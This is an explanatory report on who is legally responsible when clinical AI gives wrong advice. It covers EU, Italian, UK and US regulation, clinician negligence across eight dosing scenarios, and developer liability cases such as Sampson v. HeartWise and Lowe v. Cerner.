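None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported on 29 July that a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force and delayed the high-risk rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 14 and 26. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The earlier deadline for medical devices was 2 August 2027, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*, an account of the political agreement reached in May. Emergency triage software may therefore have to comply eight months before mammogram software.

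A separate reform could keep the two articles from ever applying directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising device law to put more software in lower risk classes. The proposal would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk duties do not apply directly, and the Commission could then write similar requirements into device rules. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree before the proposal becomes law.

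The argument for the change is that it would spare developers from having to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules for one product. But device law mostly regulates manufacturers, and it has no close equivalent of the hospital's duty to appoint competent overseers. If the new device rules covered only the product, that duty could disappear.

### Italy reserves the decision to the physician

Italy has written the idea of augmented intelligence into law. Article 7 of Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October that year, describes AI in health care as support for prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, and always leaves the decision to members of the medical profession. Patients have a right to know that AI is in use, and the systems must be reliable, periodically verified and updated to minimise errors. The law also provides for a national AI platform for primary care, which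 makes non-binding suggestions to doctors.

Article 7 turns the AMA's preference into a legal rule about who decides. An Italian hospital could not lawfully let software alone choose a treatment and call the result a medical decision. However, the article does not specify what a physician must do for the decision to be genuinely theirs. The rule therefore makes it easy to identify who is responsible after an error, but does little to ensure that this person could have prevented it.

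### What the British commission recommended

Great Britain's device rules are still based on directives that the EU replaced in 2021, and have no equivalent of Rule 11. Many developers therefore place their AI software in class I, the lowest, and register it without outside review. The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up an independent National Commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules.

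The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73 per cent of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The commission asked who should be liable when a clinician follows wrong advice or wrongly overrides correct advice. Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) answered that there is "no perfect solution" because fair liability depends heavily on the facts of each case. Patient Safety Learning recorded a strong consensus among respondents that AI should augment professionals and not be fully responsible for clinical decisions. Some respondents suggested sharing liability according to the circumstances.

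The National Commission into the Regulation of AI published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes a model that gives manufacturers, health care providers, professionals and regulators distinct responsibilities. The commission recommends that contracts between a manufacturer and a provider state which risk controls each will supply, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". It also wants a toolbox to help providers judge whether they are ready to use a product, and better classification of software that developers now place in class I. It recommends that health departments work together so that patients can obtain redress for substandard care.

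MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes a plan to introduce new models in stages. Hospitals would first use a model under close supervision, a stage the paper compares to a learner driver's L-plates, until there was evidence that it worked safely in practice. Monitoring would then continue throughout the product's life, and the MHRA would get stronger enforcement powers.

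Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing negligence claims, welcomed the commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink" when AI goes wrong. It also agreed that professionals should not answer for risks they cannot realistically manage, but was disappointed that the report made no specific recommendations for updating product liability law, whereas the EU has adopted a new directive that expressly covers software. The organisation has an interest in moving liability away from its members, but its objection is fair, because a contract that divides costs between a hospital and a developer doesn't by itself give an injured patient a claim against the developer.

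The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, which commits it to a general direction more than to particular rules. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) lists the next steps: draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026, a full implementation plan by spring 2027, and a consultation in 2027 on which software counts as a device and which class it belongs in.

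### The doctor's professional duty

Until those reforms arrive, the most direct rules for a British doctor come from the General Medical Council (GMC), which registers doctors and can restrict or end their right to practise. The GMC applies its ordinary professional standards to AI and holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take when they use it. Its prescribing guidance makes doctors responsible for any prescription they sign, which would include one that a model drafted. Doctors must also work within the limits of their competence, act if they think unsafe equipment or systems put patients at risk, and report safety incidents involving medical devices.

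These duties can require a doctor to refuse to use a tool. A general practitioner who does not understand what a risk score measures could breach the duty to work within their competence by relying on it, even if the score is accurate. A radiologist who notices that a hospital's software keeps missing fractures must raise the problem as well as correct each report.

The GMC's position is compatible with the commission's view that professionals should not answer for risks they cannot manage, if "responsible for the decision" means responsible for using the advice sensibly, given what the doctor could have known. The GMC's position does not make the doctor solely responsible, and the developer can still be responsible for a hidden fault in the software. But the standards do not specify how much checking is enough, which a doctor with a full clinic needs to know. *How to guide and regulate for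 health and social care professionals* (2026), a workshop report from the Professional Standards Authority, identified responsibility and oversight as "urgent areas of uncertainty". The Authority oversees the GMC and other professional regulators.

### Does anyone test whether oversight works?

None of these rules expressly requires anyone to measure how often clinicians catch a model's mistakes. The AI Act comes closest. Article 9 requires developers to test a high-risk system before sale, against metrics and thresholds set in advance, to ensure that it meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14. A strict notified body could read this as requiring a study that counts how many errors radiologists accept when they review scans the software has marked wrongly. A lenient one could be satisfied with a working override function and a manual that mentions automation bias. The technical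 standards that accompany the Act could settle which reading prevails.

Device law already offers a basis for such a study. Manufacturers must reduce the risk of use error as far as possible, taking into account users' training and working environment. Accepting a wrong recommendation is arguably a foreseeable use error.

Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the system once it is in use, but not the people overseeing it. The logs could help if they record when clinicians reject the advice. But if radiologists override only 2 per cent of the software's findings, the software may be very accurate or the radiologists may have stopped checking them. To find out which, the hospital would have to compare a sample of cases with the patients' later diagnoses. Six months of logs may not be enough, because a missed tumour may not be found until the next screening appointment, often two or three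 years later.

Britain could study the question in the third phase of AI Airlock, the MHRA's programme for trying out regulatory methods with developers and health care partners. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reported that this phase will test ways to monitor AI devices after hospitals start using them, and that the results will inform MHRA guidance. The announced aim is device safety. But the commission observed that an AI product's performance can depend on the people and workflows around it, which is a good reason to measure how well clinicians catch errors in the same trials.

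## When is a clinician negligent for following or rejecting a model's advice?

Whatever regulators require of the software or the hospital, a patient who wants compensation from a clinician usually has to prove negligence. In the United States this is mostly a matter of state law. The patient must show that each of four elements is more likely than not:

- Duty: the clinician owed the patient care, as a physician does after agreeing to treat someone.
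- Breach: the clinician fell below the standard of care.
- Causation: the breach led to the injury.
- Harm: the patient suffered a real injury, not just a narrow escape.

AI rarely affects duty or harm, so much of the argument will be about breach, meaning whether the clinician fell below the standard of care. Courts have traditionally measured that standard by custom. Expert witnesses from the same specialty tell the jury what competent physicians do in the same situation, and a physician who did that is usually not found negligent.

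Courts have hardly begun to apply these rules to AI. There was essentially no case law when Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) analyzed how courts might do so in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) still called the case law sparse, and by mid-2024 no court had directly ruled on how using an AI system changes the standard of care. Most answers are therefore predictions based on general malpractice law.

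### One patient and eight possible outcomes

Price and colleagues describe eight scenarios, based on whether the AI recommends standard care, whether its advice is correct, and whether the physician follows it.

A cardiologist is prescribing a blood thinner for a man with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Guidelines and common practice call for the full dose because he does not meet the published criteria for a lower one. Software in the hospital's records system recommends either the full dose or half of it. In this simplified example, only one of the two doses is right for him and the other always injures him, by leading to a stroke if it is too low or causing a serious bleed if it is too high.

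| Scenario | Model recommends | Advice | Cardiologist | Result | Likely liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full dose (standard) | Right | Follows | Full dose, no injury | No |
| 2 | Full dose (standard) | Right | Rejects | Half dose, stroke | Yes |
| 3 | Full dose (standard) | Wrong | Follows | Full dose, bleed | No |
| 4 | Full dose (standard) | Wrong | Rejects | Half dose, no injury | No |
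| 5 | Half dose (non-standard) | Right | Follows | Half dose, no injury | No |
| 6 | Half dose (non-standard) | Right | Rejects | Full dose, bleed | No, but this could change |
| 7 | Half dose (non-standard) | Wrong | Follows | Half dose, stroke | Yes, but this could change |
| 8 | Half dose (non-standard) | Wrong | Rejects | Full dose, no injury | No |

In scenarios 1, 4, 5 and 8 the patient is not hurt, so he has no claim, even where the cardiologist departed from standard practice. In scenarios 3 and 6 the patient bleeds, but the cardiologist gave the dose that competent colleagues would have given, and so did not breach the duty of care. The cardiologist could be liable only in scenarios 2 and 7, where the patient has a stroke on a non-standard dose.

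The model's advice doesn't change any of these results. The cardiologist is likely to be liable whenever the half dose ends in a stroke, whether the model recommended that dose or advised against it. But Scenario 2 would probably look worse to a jury, because the hospital's records would show that the cardiologist rejected correct advice.

Real cases are less clear, especially on causation. Suppose 6 in 100 men like this one have a stroke within a year on the half dose, and 4 in 100 on the full dose. The full dose would then have prevented only two of every six strokes. This man would more likely than not have had his stroke anyway, so he could prove a breach and still lose. Some states let patients in this position claim for the lost chance of a better outcome.

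The table sorts advice by how things turned out, so "right" there does not mean "reasonable". A jury should judge the cardiologist on what a competent physician could have known when writing the prescription.

### Why it is safest to use AI for confirmation

Scenarios 5 to 8, in which the software recommends the half dose, show the incentive this creates. If the cardiologist follows the advice, the patient either is unharmed or has a stroke and probably sues. If the cardiologist rejects it, the patient may bleed but would probably lose a lawsuit. A cardiologist who cared only about liability would prescribe the full dose every time.

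*4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, by Ridley, quotes the authors drawing the same conclusion, that the safest legal use of medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes". They warned that physicians may reject better advice as a result, sometimes to the patient's detriment.

Rejecting a good model's advice could harm many patients. Suppose the model recommends the half dose for 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. If the cardiologist always follows it, ten patients have strokes and may have good claims, whereas if the cardiologist always rejects it, 90 patients bleed and none of them is likely to win a claim.

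Physicians do not choose treatments only to avoid lawsuits, and using a model to confirm standard care has some value. The model can catch a typing error in a dose or save a search through the guidelines. But if physicians ignore a model whenever its advice differs from their own judgment, patients lose the benefit of any advice that is better than standard care, and hospitals have less reason to pay for the model.

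The FDA's exemption also encourages developers to build software that usually recommends standard care, because it favours software that follows published guidelines. Clinicians' incentive to reject non-standard advice matters more for a model whose advice relies on patterns in patient data that no guideline yet describes.

### How following AI could become standard care

Liability in scenarios 6 and 7 could change as medical custom changes. If cardiologists commonly relied on dosing software, one who followed its advice to give a half dose would be doing what competent colleagues do, and the stroke in scenario 7 would no longer be evidence of a breach.

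Price and colleagues predicted that relying on AI would become a defence well before courts held physicians liable for rejecting it, HealthExec reported. One reason is the "respectable minority" or "two schools of thought" rule, which protects physicians who follow an approach accepted by a respectable minority of the profession. The rule can start to protect cardiologists who use the software once a respectable minority of them do, and it can protect the few who still prescribe the old way if almost everyone else later adopts it.

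Early adopters take the greatest risk, because the rule does not protect them until enough respected colleagues agree. This makes custom harder to change, since some physicians must depart from it first.

The change is likely to come one application at a time. FDA clearance, a specialty society's endorsement or a mention in a practice guideline would all help a cardiologist show that following a particular model was acceptable. A court would still rely mainly on experts' testimony about what competent physicians do. Experiments suggest that lay people may already be more lenient than the traditional rule toward a physician who follows AI advice, but jurors' opinions are not the same as medical custom.

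Even when using a model is standard care, a physician who follows it blindly will fall short of that standard. Prescribing ten times the safe dose on the software's recommendation is still a mistake that any competent colleague would have caught. It is harder to decide how far a physician must investigate advice whose basis nobody can inspect. One possible test is whether the physician knew how the developer had validated the model and for which patients.

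### The 2024 restatement

Courts could also give custom less weight. The American Law Institute (ALI), a private organisation of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes "restatements", summaries of the law that courts often consult but do not have to follow. Its members approved a restatement on medical malpractice at their 2024 annual meeting, according to the institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025). Medical Economics (2025) described it as the institute's first restatement devoted to the subject.

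The restatement defines reasonable medical care as "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances (quoted in Epocrates' *Malpractice*, 2025). *Chapter 4.B.1*, from UNLV's law school teaching materials, explains that custom informs this standard but does not determine it. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson, King and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025) notes that juries can sometimes override customary practice if it falls short of contemporary standards. The restatement also embraces evidence-based guidelines but leaves open how courts should treat guidelines of uneven quality.

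In scenario 6, where the man bled on the full dose, the experts' agreement that most cardiologists prescribe that dose would no longer necessarily defeat his claim. His lawyer could argue that trials had shown the model to be better and that competent cardiologists knew it. In scenario 7, the cardiologist could use similar evidence to defend the half dose, even if few colleagues had yet adopted it. Clinicians would face more legal risk than before when they used AI only for confirmation, and less when they used it to improve on standard care.

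The practical effect may be modest, however. The new standard still depends on what the profession regards as competent, so a jury cannot simply prefer a model's advice to the consensus among cardiologists. The guideline in the invented case also recommends the full dose, and the restatement gives guidelines more weight. The restatement would make the biggest difference where a guideline already endorses a model but physicians have not yet started using it. Epocrates adds that states may adopt the ALI's recommendations to different degrees and at different times, so the same prescription could be negligent in one state but not in another.

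### Could ignoring a good model be negligent?

American courts have overridden medical custom before. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held ophthalmologists negligent for not testing a patient in her early thirties for glaucoma, which damaged her sight. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test people under 40 because glaucoma is so rare at that age. The court nonetheless found that reasonable care required the test, which was simple, harmless and inexpensive.

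A model that already runs on the patient's record is also inexpensive to consult, but it is less clearly harmless, because false alarms can lead to unnecessary treatment and take time that other patients need. The comparison with *Helling* is therefore strongest for a model that has few false alarms and detects a serious, treatable condition.

The patient in scenario 6 would have to prove that the model was reliable for people like him and not just on average, that the cardiologist knew or should have known this, and that following its advice would have prevented the bleed. If 19 out of 20 of the model's dose warnings were wrong, rejecting this one might have been reasonable even though it turned out to be correct.

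Much would depend on how the cardiologist rejected the advice. Leaving a recommendation unread is hard to defend, for much the same reason as leaving a laboratory result unread. A cardiologist who noticed and recorded that the software had used an old kidney test would have a good defense. A physician in a small clinic without the software is in a different position, because the standard of care usually takes account of the resources available.

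Courts may well find physicians negligent for failing to look at a validated model's advice sooner than they find them negligent for disagreeing with it. Treating disagreement as negligence would probably require strong evidence from clinical trials and the profession's endorsement. The law professor Michael Froomkin and colleagues have warned that if physicians had to defer to AI, they could lose the skills needed to notice when its performance declined. Physicians are unlikely to have to defer soon, because the respectable minority rule lets them keep practising in the older way.

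### What medical boards expect

A medical board could act in any of the eight scenarios, even those in which nobody was hurt. The main guidance for boards is *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB). The FSMB represents the boards but does not license anyone, so its guidance takes effect only as far as individual boards adopt it.

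The guidance makes the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any harm. It recommends more scrutiny the closer a tool's functions come to practising medicine. Mammogram software that only marks an image would therefore receive less scrutiny than a language model that proposes a diagnosis.

Physicians who follow AI advice should be prepared to explain why. Adopting a recommendation without a rationale may fall below the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome may be". In scenario 1, the cardiologist gave the right dose on the software's advice and nobody was hurt, but a board could still object if that advice was the cardiologist's only reason for the dose.

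Physicians who reject the advice should record their reasons and be ready to defend them if the patient does badly. Generally, the reason should be that following the advice would not have met the standard of care. A cardiologist who refuses the half dose can give that reason because the dose is non-standard, while one who accepts it must explain the departure. The guidance thus strengthens the incentive to use AI for confirmation, at least while courts and boards measure the standard of care by custom.

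The FSMB accepts that some useful algorithms are too complex for anyone to explain step by step. It still expects physicians to offer a "reasonable interpretation" of how the tool reached its output and to explain why following or ignoring it met the standard of care. This is hard when the developer has disclosed little. The FSMB partly addresses the problem by asking hospitals to give physicians training and performance reports, and by calling for tools that boards can audit.

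It also says that physicians should tell patients when and how they use AI, and get consent before using it in their care. Many boards could act on poor documentation without new powers, since inadequate medical records were already the basis for 6 per cent of disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019.

The FSMB (2026) has since set up a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines for boards. The workgroup will focus on tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision.

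### The federal rule on biased tools

A separate duty applies when a model's advice is worse for some groups of patients than for others. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied that ban to decision support in a regulation, 45 CFR 92.210 (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024).

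The rule applies to any "automated or non-automated" tool that supports clinical decisions, so it covers paper flowcharts as well as language models. It applies whether or not the FDA regards the software as a device. Hospitals, physicians' practices and others that receive the money must not discriminate through such tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must also make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use those characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The last two duties took effect on 1 May 2025.

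*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*, a January 2025 letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, explained what counts as reasonable. The office said it would consider an organisation's size, what the developer had told the organisation, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. One example was an equation that estimates kidney function differently for Black patients, which has led to fewer of them being referred to specialists or placed on transplant lists. A hospital could switch to a version that does not adjust for race, or make sure that the adjustment does not prevent patients from being referred.

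Another example in the letter was the pulse oximeter, which can overestimate blood oxygen in patients with darker skin. An oximeter does not take race as an input, so a literal reading of the duty to look for tools that do would not cover it. The same is true of a model that uses a proxy for race, such as a patient's postcode. In *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination*, La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2025) called on health systems to address such proxies and audit high-risk tools, and on regulators to provide standardised guidance.

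The regulation remains in force, but its scope is less certain than before. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the wider rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirmed that the other provisions, including 92.210, remain in effect.

Then, in July 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its rules for Title VI, the 1964 law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, even if nobody intended it. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) noted that the change applies only to Title VI. But Section 1557 borrows its list of racial protections and some of its enforcement procedures from Title VI. Milbank Memorial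 Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* argued that Congress based Section 1557 on a disparate-impact model too.

The kidney equation is still a fairly clear target for enforcement, because it explicitly treats patients differently by race. Enforcement is less certain against a model that never uses race but misses more disease in Black patients, since its bias may be unintended. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. The hospital's explicit duties to look for risky inputs and reduce the risk have not changed.

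### State laws on review and disclosure

Several states have turned parts of the medical boards' advice into legal duties. Since September 2025, Texas Senate Bill 1188 has let health care practitioners use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations only if they review all records the AI creates, to the Texas Medical Board's standards, and tell patients that they use it. A second Texas law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires providers to disclose the use of AI in a patient's care by the day the care begins or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible.

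Illinois has a narrower but stricter law for mental health. Since August 2025, it has barred licensed therapists from letting AI produce treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations unless the therapist reviews and approves them.

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages to patients about their clinical information. If generative AI writes the message, the provider must include a notice that AI wrote it and explain how to contact a human. The provider can omit the notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. This exemption gives busy clinics a reason to review messages, but also to record a review when the professional barely read the message.

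These laws can affect a malpractice case because many states let a jury treat the breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence. The patient would still have to prove that the breach caused the injury. If a Texas cardiologist failed to disclose the dosing software but would have prescribed the same dose without it, the missing disclosure probably did not cause the stroke.

None of the four laws sets a minimum time or method for a review. If a therapist in Illinois approved an AI-written treatment plan after a few seconds and the patient came to harm, a jury would still have to decide whether that was reasonable care.

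## Can the patient sue the developer or the hospital?

A patient who cannot prove that a clinician was negligent may still have a claim against the company that built the software or the hospital that installed it. American appeals courts have decided few such cases. Two of the most informative involve conventional software, not machine learning, and they turned out differently for the developer.

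### Sampson v. HeartWise

In August 2015 Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, for a heart check. His father had recently died of a congenital heart defect, and he wanted to know whether he had inherited it. The clinic used a screening programme licensed from a company called HeartWise.

According to the opinion in FindLaw's *Alicia Marie Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas, where employees entered them into the company's software. The software labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal" using fixed protocols written by a doctor at a University of Minnesota screening centre. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report before it went back to the clinic.

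Sampson's report listed his heart ultrasound as normal. A nurse practitioner went through it with him in September and, according to his mother, told him in effect that he was healthy. He collapsed and died 17 days later. An autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition. According to a footnote in Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, Dr Saylor, one of the two physicians who owned the clinic, testified that "no one interpreted" the ultrasound film before Sampson died.

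His widow sued for wrongful death, alleging both negligence and fraud. The trial court gave all the defendants summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial. In May 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court partly reversed that decision:

| Defendant | Negligence | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| HeartWise, the developer | Claim fails | Claim can proceed |
| Isaac Health, the clinic | Claim can proceed | Claim fails |
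| The two physicians | Claim can proceed | Not alleged |

The negligence claims against the clinic and physicians survived because those defendants had never asked for summary judgment on them. The court did not decide whether anyone at the clinic had been careless.

HeartWise relied heavily on its licence, under which the clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". Its lawyers compared the software to an X-ray, which a doctor orders and then interprets. The court agreed that the physicians were responsible for reading the scans, making a diagnosis and referring Sampson to a cardiologist. The widow's own cardiology expert testified that the programme was designed for people in their fifties, that the clinic should not have put a 29-year-old through it, and that he was "not criticizing HeartWise".

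The developer, HeartWise, was not liable partly because its licence left final decisions to doctors, the reason Bettelheim gave in summarising the case. But the court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering data correctly and for having accurate protocols. The widow had not alleged a mistake in either and had no evidence of one. If she had, the licence might not have protected HeartWise.

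The fraud claim also survived, because a jury could find that HeartWise's website had helped persuade Sampson to go to the clinic. The court did not rule on whether the advertising was false. But a developer takes a risk if it tells doctors its product is only a screening tool and promises patients more.

With fixed protocols, an expert can compare a patient's measurement with the written threshold. A machine-learning model may have no such threshold, so a patient would probably need statistical evidence to show that the model was inaccurate.

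### Lowe v. Cerner

A claim about the software's design was more successful in Virginia. The Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022) concerned Michael Taylor, a 25-year-old with sleep apnoea who had his gall bladder removed in April 2016. His surgeon, Alexandria Booth, wanted a monitor to measure his blood oxygen continuously after the operation and sound an alarm if it fell. She entered the order in the hospital's records software, which Cerner had developed.

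The order screen showed a start time of 4:34 that afternoon. Booth chose "daily" and "once" from the menus. She did not know that "once" triggered a default start of 10:00 the next morning. The hospital had chosen that default to suit its pharmacy, but Cerner had programmed the screen to keep showing 4:34, and the hospital could not change this.

Boranian (2022), a lawyer who blogs about defending drug and device companies, pointed out that the correct time did appear on a second screen. But Booth had entered 30 orders, and she would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to see this one. She approved them all at once, which the software allowed. Nobody monitored Taylor's oxygen overnight. At about 10:30 the next morning, Booth found him unresponsive, with brain damage.

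His grandmother, Ruby Lowe, settled with the hospital and the surgeon's employer, then sought $50 million from Cerner for negligent design and failure to warn. The trial court gave Cerner summary judgment, but the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to send both claims back for trial.

Cerner's software had passed a federal certification programme that covered safe design. The majority held that this did not defeat the claim, because Virginia law also lets a patient rely on industry standards or on what users reasonably expect. Lowe's experts cited two published usability standards for records software. They also found a 2009 complaint from another hospital, where a physician's medication order had silently moved to the next day. Cerner had responded by displaying the start time in a brighter colour at that hospital.

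Judge Wilkinson dissented. He thought Lowe had sued Cerner because it had "a deep pocket", and he blamed the people caring for Taylor. Nurses had missed a check of Taylor's vital signs due at about 9:00 and had not acted on his anaesthetist's handwritten request for the same monitoring. Staff had used the software for six years without a similar accident. Wilkinson's point about the deep pocket explains why patients sue developers even when they have a good case against a clinician. Virginia limits malpractice damages, and Lowe's settlement was within that limit.

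The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, and it only allowed a jury to hear the case. It is still useful to patients' lawyers. Sampson's widow had failed, but Lowe succeeded on appeal, largely because she identified specific features that Cerner had built and could have changed.

### Is software a product?

Someone injured by a defective product can often sue its maker under strict liability, without proving that the maker was careless. But strict liability applies only to products, and *The product vs. service debate* (Colton, 2023), from the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that most US decisions, and the two restatements that courts consult on the subject, suggest that software is not a product. *Lowe* did not settle the question, because Virginia does not recognise strict liability and the claims were for negligence.

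The "clinician decides" label helps developers here because it makes their software look like a reference book. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that a publisher was not strictly liable for a mushroom encyclopedia after two readers ate poisonous mushrooms, because the ideas in a book are not products. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A program that marks tumours on a mammogram is arguably more like a chart. A language model that discusses possible diagnoses is closer to the book, although it generates new text for each patient.

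Recent cases about consumer chatbots have weakened the argument that software cannot be a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that strict liability did not apply because software is not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claim. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported that she held the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app".

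That distinction is hard to apply to medical AI. If a diagnostic app doesn't show how uncertain its results are, the fault is probably in its design. If it names the wrong disease, the developer could argue that the diagnosis is an idea. A patient's lawyer would therefore be wise to challenge the features that produced the wrong answer, much as Lowe's lawyers did, and not just the answer.

The ruling was an early one, and Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such victories may give plaintiffs "false hope". Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that Character.AI has since settled. An appeal court is therefore unlikely to review the judge's reasoning in that case.

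Other courts may soon have to decide. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In a separate California case, Google argued in May that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suited to product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

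Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reported a new case in which a Florida pastor blames ChatGPT for a delay in getting care before a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. A ruling that ChatGPT is a product would also help hospital patients. But the pastor consulted the chatbot himself, so the case would not show how much a clinician's involvement protects a developer.

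In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed settling the question by statute. Their AI LEAD Act would make all AI systems products under federal law, including those used in health care, according to Hooper Lundy's *Durbin, Hawley Join to Introduce Products Liability Cause of Action Bill* (2025). Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that the act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over an earlier injury. Congress has not passed it.

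Illinois legislators are considering a similar bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026). It would also treat an organisation that deploys a system as its developer if the organisation substantially changed the system or caused the harm by deliberately misusing it. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes a narrower proposal to make chatbot providers strictly liable.

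### Proving a defect and a safer design

Even if software is a product, one wrong answer does not make it defective. Mammogram software that finds 90 per cent of tumours misses one in ten even when it works as its developer intended. The patient has to show that the design was unreasonably dangerous, which in many states means proving that the developer could have used a safer design.

States differ on how much safer an alternative design must be. McGuireWoods' *Decisions in Pelvic Mesh Suit Clarify West Virginia Products Liability Law* reports that, in a 2024 case about a surgical mesh, West Virginia's highest court held that it is enough if a feasible design that existed at the time would have substantially reduced the risk of the patient's injury, even if it would not have eliminated that risk.

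Suppose that the software missed 12 tumours in every 100, and that training it on more images of dense breast tissue would have cut this to 8. On average, the better version would have found only four of the 12 missed tumours, so a patient could not show from these figures alone that it would probably have found hers. With software, unlike with a drug, an expert can test the alternative on her own case by running her original scan through it and checking whether it marks the tumour. She would need the scan, the version of the software that the hospital used and a working alternative, and the developer may hold both versions of the software.

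A developer can also argue that the clinician is part of the design. If radiologists reliably catch what the software misses, the two together may be safe enough. The argument is reasonable if the developer has tested how well radiologists catch those errors. It is weaker if the product discourages checking, as Cerner's software arguably did by letting a surgeon approve 30 orders without reading them.

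### Warning the clinician instead of the patient

A maker can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which nearly every US state applies to prescription drugs and many medical devices, the maker meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the clinician. The clinician then decides what the patient needs to know.

The "clinician decides" label helps the developer most directly under the learned intermediary doctrine, which rests on the same idea. If the developer of the mammogram software tells radiologists that it misses more tumours in dense tissue, a patient who never heard about the problem probably has no claim for failure to warn. Even if the warning was inadequate, she generally has to show that a better one would have changed what the radiologist did.

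But the doctrine developed for physicians who choose a drug for a patient and can read its label. A hospital usually chooses the AI software, and the radiologist may never see the manual. Courts have not settled whether warning the hospital's purchasing department is enough. *Lowe* concerned the duty to warn users, not this doctrine, but it gives patients some support. The Fourth Circuit held that Cerner's duty extended to Booth as well as to the hospital that bought the software.

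The doctrine concerns warnings, so it does not defeat a claim that the design was defective. It also fits poorly when a company advertises directly to patients, as HeartWise did. In 1999, New Jersey's highest court made an exception for drugs advertised to consumers, but few states have followed it.

### Did the clinician's decision break the chain?

The developer may argue that the clinician's mistake, not the software, caused the injury. In law, a superseding cause is a later act that takes over all the responsibility. "The clinician decides" seems to describe such a cause, since the clinician had the training and authority to stop the error but did not.

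In *Lowe*, Cerner blamed the surgeon, the nurses and the hospital's settings. The majority answered that an injury can have several legal causes and that Lowe did not have to rule out the others. To escape liability by blaming others under Virginia law, Cerner would have to prove that someone else's negligence was the only cause and that its own had not contributed "in the slightest degree". It could not rely on a mistake that its software had set in motion.

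Under that test, a radiologist who misses a tumour because the software left it unmarked has probably not broken the chain of causation. The developer sold the software to influence how radiologists read scans, and it could foresee that some would trust it too much. The developer would have a much better defence if the radiologist saw the tumour but forgot to report it. If the radiologist never opened the software's results, the software's failure to mark the tumour did not cause the miss.

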